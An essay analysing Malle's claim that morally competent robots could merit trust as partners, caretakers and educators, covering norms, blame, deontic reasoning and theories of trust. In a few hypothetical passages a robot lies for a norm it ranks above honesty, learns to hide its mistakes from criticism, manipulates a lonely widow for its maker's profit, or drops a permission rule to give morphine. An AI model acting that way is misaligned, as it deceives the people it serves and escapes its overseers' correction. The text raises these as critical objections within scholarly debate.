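# Could morally competent robots be trusted as partners, caretakers and educators?

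## The claim and its background

In 2015 Bertram Malle, a psychologist at Brown University, published an article on what a robot would need to deal competently with right and wrong. It appeared in print in 2016 in *Ethics and Social Robots*, a special issue of the journal *Ethics and Information Technology*. Malle, who called his outlook optimistic, wrote that if designers truly commit themselves to building morally competent robots, the machines could be "trustworthy and productive partners, caretakers, educators" and could belong to human communities. He thought that such competence "may be a prerequisite" for resolving "at least some" of the ethical concerns that robots raise, though it would not settle all of them. By moral competence he meant the capacities that an agent needs to deal adequately with moral tasks, including a grasp of norms, the standards of conduct that members of a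 community expect of one another and enforce.

Malle illustrated the three roles with imagined robots. A partner works with a person towards shared goals. In one case, a robot patrols with a police officer and privately warns him when he is about to do something wrong. A caretaker looks after a dependent person, and Malle's favourite example is a hospital robot whose patient, ill with cancer, begs for more morphine while the doctor who would have to approve it cannot be reached. Robohub's *Teaching robots to behave ethically* (2015), a popular essay by Malle, gives the example of an educator robot that practises reading with a child after school.

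Robot partners, caretakers and educators are all social robots. In *Moral Competence in Social Robots*, Malle and Scheutz (2014) apply that term to any robots that "collaborate with, look after, or help humans", and teaching belongs on the list too. A social robot must have a body, which excludes chatbots and on-screen characters, however sociable they seem, but its looks do not matter. In 2025 a humanoid placed sheet-metal parts for welding behind extra safety barriers at a BMW plant in South Carolina, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. It hardly counts as social, whereas a wheeled cabinet that reminds a widower to take his pills does. The word "help" is loose, since a robot vacuum cleaner also helps its owner. Malle's article narrows the idea to robots with which people are willing to form social relationships.

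### Robot ethics and machine morality

When Malle wrote, scholars mostly divided the ethical questions about robots between two literatures. Robot ethics covers how humans should design, use and treat robots, including whether a hospital may leave a patient alone with one and whether a robot could ever have rights. Machine morality, also known as machine ethics, covers what moral capacities a robot should have and how to build them. Work on machine morality included criteria for moral agency and mathematical proofs about a robot's moral reasoning.

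Both literatures were small and growing fast, but they rarely overlapped. Searching a database for work on robots and ethics, Malle found 41 publications up to 2004 and 88 from 2005 to 2009; for the next five years the figure is 170 in Robohub and 179 in the journal article. He pointed to *Robot Futures* (2013) by the roboticist Illah Nourbakhsh, which discusses training roboticists in ethics but not whether the robots themselves need ethics. *Machine Ethics* (2011), a collection edited by Michael and Susan Anderson, has a great deal on the capacities a robot would need for moral decisions but little on the ethical challenges facing the people who build it.

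Malle acknowledged that he was not the first to want to join robot ethics and machine morality. He proposed that the answers in robot ethics should depend on what machine morality can deliver. For example, he thought robots should perhaps always obey human commands if their moral reasoning is very limited, but not if they can recognise an immoral order. He treated robot rights, and even the use of lethal force, in the same way. Machine morality also depends on robot ethics. A robot that picked up norms as a child does, by living among people, would need somebody to raise it, and one then has to ask what those people owe the robot and what it might learn that nobody intended.

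The idea grew out of Malle's work with Matthias Scheutz, who directs the Human-Robot Interaction Laboratory at Tufts University. In 2014 the US Office of Naval Research awarded a grant to Tufts, Brown and Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute for research on giving autonomous robots moral competence. Scheutz led the project, with Malle and Selmer Bringsjord of Rensselaer as co-investigators. Malle explained the plan that May in an interview with Kevin Stacey. His own laboratory would first study how moral competence operates in humans, for instance by compiling a moral vocabulary and putting a theory of blame into a form that a computer could run. Computer scientists and roboticists would then build a prototype, and the team would test whether people found its judgements trustworthy and would put their loved ones in its care. Malle did not expect the work to produce a single formula or "moral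 module", since he thought that human morality had no such module either. "Keeping robots amoral would simply be unethical," he told Stacey, and he asked people unnerved by the project to consider a robot that looks after an ailing mother without any idea of politeness, respect or autonomy.

### The argument in four premises

Malle concludes that robots with moral competence could be trustworthy as partners, caretakers and educators, and that without moral competence at least some of the ethical concerns may stay unresolved. These are separate claims, and Malle hedged both. "Could be trustworthy" might mean only that competence leaves the possibility open, which few people would dispute. The argument below takes the more interesting reading, that competence is what would make the robot trustworthy. A single concern that nobody could resolve without moral competence would be enough to make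 the second claim true, so its importance depends on which concerns these are and how serious they are.

Malle never sets out his reasoning as a formal argument, so the following four premises reconstruct it from the article and from related writing by him and Scheutz.

1. Nobody can fully program in advance how to work with, care for or teach people, so a robot in these roles must choose for itself.
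2. A robot that chooses for itself among people merits trust only if it is morally competent.
3. Engineers can build moral competence into a robot, to the degree that its role needs.
4. A robot with that degree of competence merits trust in the role.

Premises 1 and 2 together support the assertion about a prerequisite, at least where the concern is whether people may give robots these roles at all. Premises 3 and 4 together support the assertion about trustworthy partners, caretakers and educators. Premise 2 is the claim that moral competence is necessary for trust, and premise 4 is the claim that it is sufficient. Either could be true without the other. Suppose a care robot knows and follows every norm of the ward but sometimes loses its grip and drops patients. Moral competence might still be necessary for trusting it, but would plainly not be enough. Premise 4 would hold and premise 2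 would fail if moral competence were enough for trust, but a robot without it merited just as much trust when a nurse watched it all day and could stop it at any moment.

Malle's case for the first premise begins with household appliances. According to Robohub, an iron that switches itself off after a while already has the simplest form of machine morality, because the feature prevents harm. This is enough for an iron because its circumstances hardly vary. But people are creative and adaptable, so a robot that works with them has to watch how they react to small changes and respond in turn. Programmers cannot specify all those responses beforehand, so the robot needs autonomy, the capacity to choose actions that its programmers or operators did not fix in advance.

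Recent tests of household robots offer limited support for this picture. In September 2026 the Californian company Figure reported on a humanoid that tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds in 30 homes that were new to it. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* reports that the robot completed the whole task in 56% of trials, compared with 9% for an otherwise comparable model that had not first trained on Figure's large dataset of human behaviour. These are the company's own figures and have not been independently peer reviewed. Both models had learned their behaviour, so the test does not compare learning with a fixed program. It does suggest that narrow training helps little in an unfamiliar house, and looking after toddlers is much less predictable than folding towels.

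A human could get round the first premise, however, by making the robot's choices remotely. The American company 1X takes orders for NEO, a humanoid for the home that can do only basic chores on its own. For a task it does not know, the owner can book a company employee to steer it through a virtual-reality headset, according to SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, a Czech report of November 2026. A robot controlled this way need not choose for itself, and its conduct is as moral as its operator's. But an operator must then be available whenever something unexpected happens. Malle wanted robots in education and care because those fields are short of money and people, and remote operators would save neither money nor staff unless each could look after many robots.

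On the second premise, Scheutz and Malle (2014) argue in *Think and Do the Right Thing* that robots in human societies will inevitably face morally charged situations and so need explicit mechanisms for handling them. In the morphine case, for example, the robot can give the drug, refuse it or wait for the doctor, and each choice has moral consequences for the patient. A robot that doesn't understand what is at stake could choose well only by luck. In a later chapter, *Learning How to Behave*, Malle and Scheutz write that machines in social roles need some moral competence to ensure "safety, acceptance, and justified trust". Premise 2 concerns justified trust, which differs from acceptance because people may welcome a robot into the nursery that doesn't deserve their trust.

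The last clause of the third premise makes the premise far less bold. Malle asked which human competences a robot could have and to what degree, much as people credit children with some competences in stages. He set aside whether a robot could be a full moral agent, a being that can act rightly or wrongly and that others can hold responsible. A robot also needs only the competences its role requires. An elder-care robot, for example, has to learn how to behave in a senior home but not in a kindergarten.

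This is in tension with premise 1. A narrower role gives the robot fewer norms to learn, but it also lets a programmer fix more of its behaviour in advance. Both premises can hold only where the norms are few enough to learn and people are too unpredictable for the robot's behaviour to be scripted. A senior home may well be such a place for a robot that washes and dresses the residents. A robot that only calls them to meals could run on a timetable, so the argument would not apply to it.

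Malle says least in support of the fourth premise. His best support for it is a comparison with humans, who often know what is right but do something else out of self-interest, anger or fear. A robot, "if we build it right", would have no self-interest and no strong emotions to bias its judgement, so a morally competent robot would act well more reliably than a morally competent person. This argument depends heavily on the robot being built right. A parent deciding whether to leave a child with the robot cannot see whether its makers did that, and she cannot infer it from the robot's moral competence.

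Few of the robots in use in late 2026 could test these premises. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's association, counted almost 34.2 million sales of consumer robots in 2025, most of them household machines such as floor cleaners, and about 7,000 sales of full-size humanoids for commercial and professional work (*Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%*, 2026). For 2024, it registered only 536 sales of robots that look after people at home (*Executive Summary World Robotics 2025*, 2025). IFR's *Editorial WR 2025 Service Robots* (2025) describes hospital robots that carry materials so that staff have more time for patients, and classroom robots that pupils program to learn science and technology.

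## What moral competence consists of

Three of the four premises in Malle's argument use the idea of moral competence, so the argument depends heavily on what that idea means. The moral tasks Malle has in mind include deciding what to do, judging what others have done, and talking with them about it.

### Capacities instead of moral agency

Earlier writers on machine morality mostly asked whether a robot could be a moral agent. Malle thought this question was unproductive. The proposed conditions for being an agent included a body, consciousness, a soul and free will, most of which are as hard to define as agency itself. Asking what makes an agent moral is no easier, because it requires choosing between rival ethical theories. In *When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?* (2015), Malle and Scheutz add that the usual definitions of a moral agent combine things that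 can exist separately: the capacity to decide, a grasp of norms, and whatever makes it fair for others to judge the agent's behaviour.

Malle looked instead to the capacities that people expect of one another, which an agent can have in part. Young children can often tell that another child has broken a rule well before they can reliably follow it themselves, so they have more capacity for moral judgement than for moral action. A robot's capacities could be just as uneven, and in some jobs that would not matter. A robot that watches a shop for theft has to recognise a violation but can leave the response to the manager, whereas a robot nurse often has to respond on the spot.

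The list divides moral competence into five elements: moral vocabulary, norms, moral judgement, moral decision and action, and moral communication. The robot nurse needs all five in the morphine case, where it cannot get the doctor's approval.

### Vocabulary and norms

A moral vocabulary contains words for norms ("fair", "obligation", "prohibited"), for breaking them ("reckless", "thief", "knowingly") and for responding to violations ("blame", "excuse", "forgiveness"). Adults use these words to teach norms and to argue about them. Schmiljun (2017), in *Robot Morality*, a critique of Malle's account, asks why a robot should need human words when binary code is more precise. Code may well be better for storing norms, but the robot also has to understand what the patient says when he begs, and his choice of words is useful evidence. If he calls it cruel to leave him like this, he is accusing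 somebody of breaking a norm, which he would not be doing if he asked for another pillow.

Since the human moral vocabulary is very large, Malle proposed to start a robot off with a small set of typical words. Voiklis, Cusimano and Malle (2014), in *A Social-Conceptual Map of Moral Criticism*, looked for such words among 28 verbs of moral criticism. They put each verb into the same sentence, in which a man criticized a woman in that way "for the bad thing she had done", and recruited 300 people to rate the verbs. Each person rated all 28 on one of 12 properties, such as how intense the man's emotion was, or whether he was doing something public or only thinking it. The raters largely agreed with one another, and the 12 properties could be reduced to two dimensions, the intensity of the criticism and whether the critic directs it at the offender, which divide the verbs into four groups. The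 researchers picked the clearest examples from each group for a robot to master. The study covers only responses to violations, so the words for norms and for breaking them would need similar work.

Moral words are of little use without the norms they refer to. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019) defines a norm as an instruction to do or not do something in a certain context, provided that enough members of a community follow it and demand that others do too. Queuing for coffee is a norm, but taking milk in it is only a widespread preference, because people don't demand it of each other. Values such as fairness and dignity are broader and apply to many kinds of action in many contexts.

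Norms are harder to separate from goals, and the difference matters because engineers already know how to give robots goals. A goal is a state an agent wants to bring about. A norm also involves what other people expect, and it often calls for something the agent would rather not do. Malle and colleagues say an agent complies with a norm only if it knows that the community follows and demands the norm, and acts on it for that reason. A robot that dims the lights at ten because a timer has run out therefore conforms to the ward's norm of quiet nights without complying with it.

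Most norms belong to a particular context. When Malle and colleagues asked people what one is supposed to do in various everyday scenes, such as a boardroom or a jogging path, 95% of the norms they named applied to only one scene. A robot must therefore work out which norms apply where it is. It could gather clues, such as the room, the time of day and who is present in what role, until one context became the most likely, and then activate all the norms for that context. Alternatively, each thing it noticed could activate its own norms. A sleeping patient would activate the norm of silence, and somebody else's phone would activate the norm against touching it. The robot would not need to identify the context as a whole, because things that belong together usually occur together. Nobody knows which method humans use. Both should be easier in a nursing home than in the world at large, because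 a nursing home contains fewer contexts.

Norms also differ in strength. English speakers can call an action anything from "suggested" to "required", or from "frowned upon" to "forbidden". Malle and colleagues represent a norm's strength as a number from 0 for a prohibited action, through 0.5 for an optional one, to 1 for a prescribed one. A robot could estimate the number from how many people follow the norm, how forcefully they insist on it and how severely they react when someone breaks it. When the robot plans, a prescription creates a goal and a prohibition stops it from pursuing one.

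In the morphine case, the robot has to recognise that it is on a ward, where it must relieve pain, must not give morphine without approval and should not leave a distressed patient alone. At home, the patient's daughter might give him his tablets without asking anyone. Schmiljun objects that designers would have to decide whether to build in all the norms on the planet or work country by country. Malle can answer that the robot needs only the norms of the place where it works. That makes the task smaller, but it does not settle what the robot should do when the norms of the patient's community conflict with those of the ward.

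### Judging events and people

People judge events quickly. A visitor who sees a patient groaning with nobody beside him notices at once that something is wrong. Blaming a person takes more information, and the theory of blame that Malle developed with Guglielmo and Monroe describes how people gather it. They ask whether the person caused the bad event and whether she did so intentionally. If she did, they look for her reasons, which may justify the act. If she caused it unintentionally, they ask whether she should have prevented it and whether she could have.

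Malle and Scheutz illustrate this with a woman called Sharon, who takes a T-shirt out of a shop without paying. About 75% of people consider this intentional. If they learn that she was homeless and needed a shirt, they become sure it was intentional and know why she did it. If they learn that she forgot to take it off in the fitting room, they see it as an accident. A robot would also have to start by presuming that the act was intentional, then become more or less sure as it learned more.

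The robot nurse could apply this model to the missing doctor, whose silence is part of why the patient is still in pain. If he saw the call and declined it, the robot needs to know why, since he may be resuscitating someone else. If his battery died, the robot should ask whether he ought to have charged the phone or named a deputy. The answer has practical consequences because the doctor may ring back in ten minutes if he is busy, but not if his phone is dead.

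To make such judgements, a robot must divide what it sees and hears into separate events, trace their causes, infer intentions from behaviour and work out what would have happened if somebody had acted differently. Malle thought a robot might do all this without emotion.

### Deciding what to do

Malle and Scheutz hold that competent moral action requires real decision making. The robot should represent the problem and its options, look for relevant information, weigh it, and choose a course of action that it can still revise. The hard cases are those in which two norms conflict.

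Scheutz and Malle work through a relative of the morphine case in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. In their version, a largely immobile patient wakes at home in excruciating pain and asks a care robot for medication, but the robot cannot contact its remote supervisor. Writing O for "it is obligatory that", the robot starts from two rules and two facts:

1. If the robot has no permission, then O(not give the drug).
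2. If the patient is in pain, then O(give the drug).
3. The robot has no permission.
4. The patient is in pain.

Statements 1 and 3 together imply O(not give the drug), while 2 and 4 imply O(give the drug). The robot cannot do both, so the rules alone do not determine which it should do.

Scheutz and Malle try to resolve the conflict with Kant's principle that "ought" implies "can". The robot has a duty to obtain permission, but it cannot do so, so the duty lapses. They then let the robot also drop the rule against giving the drug without permission, and have it record this reasoning so that it can justify itself to the supervisor later. This second step does not follow. The robot can still withhold the drug, so Kant's principle leaves the prohibition in force. At most, the principle shows that the robot cannot be under both obligations at once, but it does not determine which one applies.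 The choice seems easy in their example only because they stipulate that the drug will do no harm. But too much morphine can stop a patient's breathing, which is a good reason for a ward to insist on a doctor's approval.

A robot could resolve the conflict by comparing the strength of the norms. Malle and colleagues describe an algorithm with which a robot tries to obey as many norms as possible and to keep the total penalty for its violations low. The penalty is larger for stronger norms and longer violations. Suppose, to use invented figures, that giving morphine without approval carries a penalty of 60 and each minute of severe pain a penalty of 1. The robot would then wait if it expected the doctor within an hour, and otherwise give the drug at once. If the penalty for unapproved morphine were 600, it would wait for a doctor expected within ten hours. Almost all of the moral difficulty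 is in choosing the figures, since the calculation itself is trivial.

By 2014, Scheutz's laboratory had started to build something simpler into DIARC, its control software for robots. Scheutz and Malle explain that one component checks each step of a plan against a list of impermissible actions. If a step is on the list, the component searches for a permissible alternative. On the ward, this could mean moving the patient into a more comfortable position or ringing a different doctor. If it finds no alternative, it consults the robot's moral reasoner, where there is one, about whether not acting would be worse. If the moral reasoner recommends an exception, the robot acts, but the action stays on the list for next time. This procedure has the merit of treating a situation as a dilemma only after the search for alternatives fails, but it still needs a moral reasoner that gives good answers.

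Some critics object that a robot built to be moral has no choice and so isn't really making moral decisions. Malle replied that such a robot would still have to learn new norms, and could act badly because it hadn't learned them yet. In conflicts such as the morphine case, it would also have to choose between imperfect options, each supported by an accepted norm.

### Explaining, refusing and criticising

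People explain intentional acts by giving reasons and unintentional ones by giving causes, and Malle expects a competent robot to do the same. If the robot nurse gave the morphine on purpose, it should tell the doctor that the patient was in severe pain, that it had rung four times and that the dose was small. These reasons might justify what it did. If it gave a double dose because a valve in the pump stuck, it should report this cause, which might excuse the error, and explain how to prevent it from happening again.

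The robot must also be able to refuse orders, for example if the patient's frantic son tells it to triple the dose. Malle thought that robots could be unusually good at refusing, since they do not need people to like them, and that a polite and stubborn robot might give its human colleagues the courage to object too. Criticism is more delicate, because people will probably regard robots as low in status and may not accept a reproach from one. A robot that reports the doctor for ignoring his phone could also seem disloyal to the team. Malle therefore suggested that robots in such positions first earn people's trust and then openly declare that they are obliged to report violations.

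To explain itself, a robot needs a reliable record of its own reasoning and a way to put that reasoning in terms people understand. Malle proposed that it could also predict, before acting, whether people would accept its explanation. This is a sensible check for an honest robot, but Schmiljun points out that a robot might hide its true intentions and lie for the sake of a norm it ranks above honesty. Being able to predict which explanations people will accept would help it lie convincingly. Malle said only that he hoped truthful explanations would be the default.

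### Agency and performance

A robot with all five elements might still not be a moral agent, because it might not be fair to hold it responsible for what it does. A six-year-old can apologise and can tell an accident from spite, but if she breaks a window, her parents pay for it. Malle and Scheutz predict that people will treat a robot as a moral agent, and blame it, once it seems to have norms and at least one of the other elements. People could do this and still be mistaken about whether the robot is a moral agent.

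Schmiljun goes further and argues that if a robot had all five elements, we would have to accept it as a person, because the elements match most of the characteristics that philosophers attribute to persons. But the list leaves out some that he mentions himself, such as following one's own plans in life and reflecting on one's own desires, and these could be the ones that matter. A robot nurse could handle the morphine case well without any plans for its life.

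Moral competence also differs from moral performance, which means producing morally appropriate outputs by whatever means. Imagine two robots that both withhold the morphine and keep ringing the doctor. One has weighed the patient's pain against the danger to his breathing, while the other never gives any drug when it cannot reach a doctor. That night they perform equally well. A week later, another patient stops breathing after an overdose and needs an antidote immediately. Again no doctor answers, so the second robot withholds the antidote.

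*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) distinguishes moral competence from moral performance. It defines competence as the ability to produce morally appropriate outputs "based on morally relevant considerations". The paper is about the systems behind chatbots, but the definition applies equally well to robots. Its main reason for focusing on competence is that proof of it is "likely to be the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale" (quoted by the University of Alabama at Birmingham). Performance without competence can be fragile. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) describes how researchers reversed language models' ethical verdicts by rewording a case without changing its moral content.

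Malle would accept much of this, since he and Scheutz also deny that imitating good behaviour is enough. But they spend much of their 2015 paper on what would convince people that a robot is competent. Both robots in the morphine case would have convinced the patient, at least on the first night. Haas and colleagues call for tests that look for a system's failures as well as tests that confirm its abilities, and a patient in bed can't run either kind.

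### Competence without good aims

A confidence trickster may respond to all the morally relevant considerations and still do harm. Suppose he befriends a lonely widow. He remembers her late husband's birthday, and he repays a first small loan on the promised day because he knows how much people value a kept promise. When she becomes suspicious, he gives her a valid kind of excuse, an accident he could not have prevented. Then he disappears with her savings, even though he understands the norms at least as well as an honest man does.

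The trickster is able to act rightly but has no settled tendency to do so. Whether he counts as morally competent depends on whether Malle's "moral decision and action" requires only the ability or also the tendency. Malle calls competence a "dispositional capacity", which could mean either. If competence is only an ability, a competent robot might be as untrustworthy as the trickster, and the fourth premise is false. If it includes the tendency, the fourth premise is much easier to defend, but the third becomes harder, because engineers would have to give the robot good aims as well as skills.

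The psychologist Georg Lind defines moral competence as the ability to settle problems and conflicts by thinking and discussion, "on the basis of inner moral principles", and without violence or deceit. He uses the term moral orientation for the principles a person prefers, as shown by her pattern of responses. Following Lawrence Kohlberg, who studied moral development, Lind distinguishes six types of orientation in three groups. Pre-conventional orientations concern a person's own interests, such as avoiding injury or gaining rewards. Conventional ones uphold the laws and order of society, and post-conventional ones appeal to universal principles of justice. Lind regards competence and orientation as two aspects of the same behaviour rather than separate parts, just as pitch and loudness are two aspects of the same sound.

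Lind's definition of moral competence excludes deceit, but it defines an ability, and a trickster may be able to settle things honestly and prefer not to. The trickster differs from an honest man most clearly in his orientation towards his own gain.

In *Moral Competence and Moral Orientation in Robots*, Schmiljun (2019) uses both of Lind's ideas to criticise Malle. He objects that Malle treats the elements of competence as separate objects that a designer can swap or leave out. He also argues that Malle and Scheutz concentrate on the cognitive side of morality, whereas a robot needs a moral orientation too. The first objection is not very strong. Malle and Scheutz themselves say that the other elements depend on norms, and some children recognise violations before they can avoid them, which suggests that the elements can be separated to some extent. Schmiljun also concedes that the two theories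 have many parallels and could be merged.

His point about orientation is better. He likens orientation to Malle's system of norms, but they are different, because the trickster knows the whole system and does not act for its sake.

Malle's comparison of robots with humans provides the basis for a reply. The trickster cheats because he wants the money, but a robot built without self-interest would not be tempted. It would also have less need for the empathy and self-control that humans use to restrain their self-interest. Malle suggested that goals might then replace norms, since the goals would conform to the norms from the start. In Lind's terms, the designer would leave out the pre-conventional orientations, and Schmiljun himself wonders whether that would be the sensible choice.

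A robot without selfish desires lacks one motive for doing harm, but it can still have bad aims. The company that sells a care robot could design it to befriend the widow and steer her towards a more expensive subscription. The robot would then exploit her without being greedy itself. An aim can also be kind but too simple. If the robot nurse wanted only to minimise pain, it would have a reason to keep the cancer patient unconscious.

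Malle also wanted robots to learn from blame, and he proposed giving them a desire to become as morally competent as they can. This positive aim is a better answer to the trickster than the mere absence of greed. But people can only blame a robot for what they notice, so a robot that learns from their criticism might learn to hide its mistakes rather than behave well.

Finally, the norms themselves may be bad, since a rule becomes a norm when enough people follow it and demand that others do. Suppose the staff of a ward routinely ignore complaints about pain and reproach any nurse who objects. Ignoring these complaints is then a norm on that ward, and an unselfish robot whose goals match the local norms will ignore them too. To recognise that the ward is wrong, the robot would need something like Lind's post-conventional orientation. Malle puts abstract values such as respect at the top of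 his hierarchy of norms, and a robot could appeal to these against a bad rule. But if it learns from the same staff how much weight to give these values, it may well conclude that respect for patients matters little.

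## Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trustworthiness is whatever makes trust in someone or something deserved, whether or not anybody trusts them. The trickster had the widow's trust but did not deserve it. Malle's conclusion is about deserved trust, and philosophers disagree about whether a robot could ever deserve it. Most of them start by separating trust from reliance. A nurse relies on the lift to reach the fourth floor, and if it sticks she is annoyed but doesn't think it has wronged her. If she trusts a colleague who promised to cover her shift and he stays at home, she has a complaint against him.

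### Four accounts of trust

In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Annette Baier complained that moral philosophers had said strangely little about trust. She described a local shop where someone has poisoned food on the shelves, but customers keep buying because they have nowhere else to go. They may count on new security guards to scare off poisoners, so they still rely on other people but no longer trust them. Baier explained trust as reliance on another's good will, rather than on his habits, his fears or his concern for profit. For example, Immanuel Kant's habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down or betrayed them.

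Baier also analysed trust as a three-part relation, in which one person trusts another with something she values and gives him some discretion in looking after it. That discretion is limited. A babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple acts in an untrustworthy way, even if he means well, because nobody asked him to redecorate. A care robot could fit this part of the account well. It needs discretion, according to the first premise of Malle's argument, and a robot that knows the norms of its role would know the limits of that discretion. Good will is a harder condition to meet, because a robot may follow the ward's norms as regularly as Kant took his walks and have no attitude to the patient at all. It is a further question whether good will requires feeling, but without good will of some kind, people can only rely on the robot, not trust it.

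Karen Jones put more weight on how the trusted person responds. In her view, trust is an optimistic attitude that affects how one interprets what others do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which someone already distrusts a friend if they think she is late "because she has no regard for my feelings". Jones later described trustworthiness as competence together with direct responsiveness to the fact that somebody is counting on you. Suppose the cancer patient tells the robot nurse that he is counting on it to ring the doctor at six. An engineer could make the robot register this and give the call a higher priority for that reason alone. That would satisfy Jones's condition if "responsiveness" describes only how the robot reaches its decision. But Jones also held that only things with a will can be trusted, and it is not obvious that setting priorities this way gives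 the robot a will.

For Katherine Hawley, trusting someone to do something means believing that he has a commitment to do it and relying on him to meet it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives her example of a woman who relies on a colleague to bring her lunch. If he never committed to bringing it, she has no grounds for feeling betrayed when he doesn't. But if they regularly eat together, and he describes tomorrow's menu while she says how much she is looking forward to it, she can reasonably expect an apology if he brings nothing. In a review of Hawley's *How To Be Trustworthy*, Lewendon-Evans points out that the idea also explains distrust. People don't distrust a colleague for failing to share lunch if he made no commitment to share it.

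Hawley's account seems more open to robots, since it doesn't require good will. A robot can say that it will be back with the tablets at six, and the patient can plan around that. Malle, Fischer and colleagues, in *Trust and the Discrepancy between Expectations and Actual Capabilities of Social Robots*, describe norms as commitments to act in ways that benefit others, so a robot with norms would already have some commitments. But someone who breaks a commitment normally owes an apology or a remedy, and it is unclear what a robot could owe. Its manufacturer could make the commitment instead. The patient would then rely on the robot and trust the company, but Hawley might have rejected this solution. Bennett (2023), in *Trusting groups*, explains that Hawley was sceptical about trust in groups, mainly because she thought the distinction between trust and reliance did not apply to them.

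On Russell Hardin's account, which he called encapsulated interest, one person trusts another when she thinks he has reason to treat her interests as part of his own, typically because he wants their relationship to continue. Interests that merely happen to coincide are not enough. A customer can therefore trust a shopkeeper who checks his food because he wants to keep her as a customer, whereas Baier would call her attitude reliance rather than trust if she counted only on his concern for profit.

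Hardin's account creates a problem for Malle, who regards a robot's lack of self-interest as an advantage. A robot that wants nothing for itself doesn't want its relationship with a patient to continue, so it has no interests of its own that could include the patient's. The company that rents out the robot does want to keep its customers. But its interest is in the patient's next payment, which would give it a reason to look after her only as long as doing so keeps her paying.

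### Is trusting a machine a category mistake?

*In AI We Trust* (2020), by the philosopher Mark Ryan, argued that the idea of trusting artificial intelligence is a mistake. Ryan sorted accounts of trust into three kinds. Affective accounts require the trusted party to have emotions, normative accounts require that others can hold it responsible, and rational accounts require only grounds for predicting that it will do as expected. AI meets only the last requirement, and Ryan thought that rational "trust" was just reliance. He also worried that talk of trustworthy AI would draw attention away from the people responsible for building and using it.

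In *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?*, Wacquez, Zibetti and colleagues (2025) use sociology to develop a similar objection for social robots. They argue that trust between people involves a mutual commitment, the possibility of betrayal, a willingness to submit to the other's judgement, and the standing to make claims on each other. A robot can disappoint people by malfunctioning, but it can't betray them, and it would be odd for a person to demand that a robot treat him as he deserves. A sociologist could therefore conclude that researchers who think they are studying trust in robots are studying something else.

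Some of these conditions are too strict. Baier's examples of trust include falling asleep on a train among strangers, who have made no commitment to the sleeper and may not have noticed him. Wacquez and colleagues also assume that betrayal requires both self-interest and an intention to harm. But Baier wrote that the trusting "can be betrayed, or at least let down", and *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* criticises later philosophers for overlooking the second possibility. A friend who forgets to collect a child from school lets the parents down without gaining anything or meaning harm. So a robot's inability to betray anyone does not prove that nobody can trust it.

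The condition about making claims is more serious. There is no point in telling a lift what it ought to have done, but it would not be absurd to tell a robot nurse that could understand the complaint, explain itself and behave differently the next night. Malle's elements of moral competence are meant to give robots these abilities. The objection is therefore strongest against robots that lack moral competence, and it can't show in advance that a morally competent robot would be unfit for trust.

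The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh's 2012 work on whether people can trust robots offers one reply to the objection. In his view, trust grows out of the relationships people grow up in, where they already trust others, rather than being something separate individuals decide to grant after weighing the risks. If a robot becomes part of a household's life, trust in it may develop in the same way. Wacquez and colleagues themselves reach a similar position. They propose a middle ground in which trust is a practical, largely unreflective way of engaging with a situation, and so can extend to machines.

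Trust in robots may well arise this way, but that is not enough to establish Malle's claim, because the widow's trust in the trickster also grew out of their relationship.

Malle and Daniel Ullman have a different reply. They define trust as a relation in which one person accepts vulnerability because she expects the other's future action to have certain characteristics (HRI Scale Database, *Multidimensional Measure of Trust*, 2024). Whether the relevant characteristics concern performance, morality or both depends on the case. In *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)* (2023), they suggest that trust in its performance may be enough for a self-driving car, while a social robot that talks may need moral trust as well. On this view, we can sensibly ask how reliable a car is without asking whether it is sincere, which would be a mistake.

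Ryan could answer that trust in performance is what he calls reliance, and that the two psychologists have only renamed it. That seems right, but it doesn't address the moral half of their definition. Malle's claim doesn't depend in any important way on whether we call a patient's confidence that a robot won't drop him "trust" or "reliance". It matters much more whether a robot could really be honest with the patient or considerate toward him.

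### How psychologists measure trust in robots

The Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT) is a questionnaire in which people rate how well certain words describe a robot or another agent. In the first version, Ullman and Malle's *MDMT* (2019), they rate each word from 0 ("Not at all") to 7 ("Very") or tick "Does Not Fit". The second version adds a fifth dimension, benevolence, and changes several words. *Tactile interaction with social robots influences attitudes and behaviour* (2024) lists the second version's 20 items.

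| Type of trust | Dimension | First version, 16 items | Second version, 20 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | Reliable | reliable, predictable, someone you can count on, consistent | reliable, predictable, dependable, consistent |
| Performance | Capable, later Competent | capable, skilled, competent, meticulous | competent, skilled, capable, meticulous |
| Moral | Ethical | ethical, respectable, principled, has integrity | ethical, principled, moral, has integrity |
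| Moral | Sincere, later Transparent | sincere, genuine, candid, authentic | transparent, genuine, sincere, candid |
| Moral | Benevolent | none | benevolent, kind, considerate, has goodwill |

Malle and Ullman had expected trust to have only two dimensions. They gave people 62 words and phrases connected with trust and asked whether each was closer to trust in an agent's capacity or to personal trust (trust that the agent will not put one at risk). But the ratings fell into four groups. A larger experiment then tested whether people would also distinguish the four when judging a robot whose behaviour changed.

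For *Measuring Gains and Losses in Human-Robot Trust*, Ullman and Malle recruited 798 adults online and kept the answers of 759. Each person read about a robot working in an airport, a bar, a nuclear facility or an aeroplane, rated it, and rated it again after the description changed. In one version, a robot that had been choosing airline passengers for body searches began to disregard the airport's procedures. In another, a robot that had completed its task 7 times out of 10 now completed it 10 times, or only 4. The study had 32 conditions, with about 25 people in each, covering four settings, four dimensions of trust and changes for better or worse.

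Trust rose and fell as expected, but ratings of reliability and capability moved together, and so did ratings of ethics and sincerity. A statistical analysis of the changes found one component for each pair, and even these two components looked rather similar. However, the experiment was a weak test of the distinctions within each pair, because the new information about capability and sincerity hardly affected anyone's ratings.

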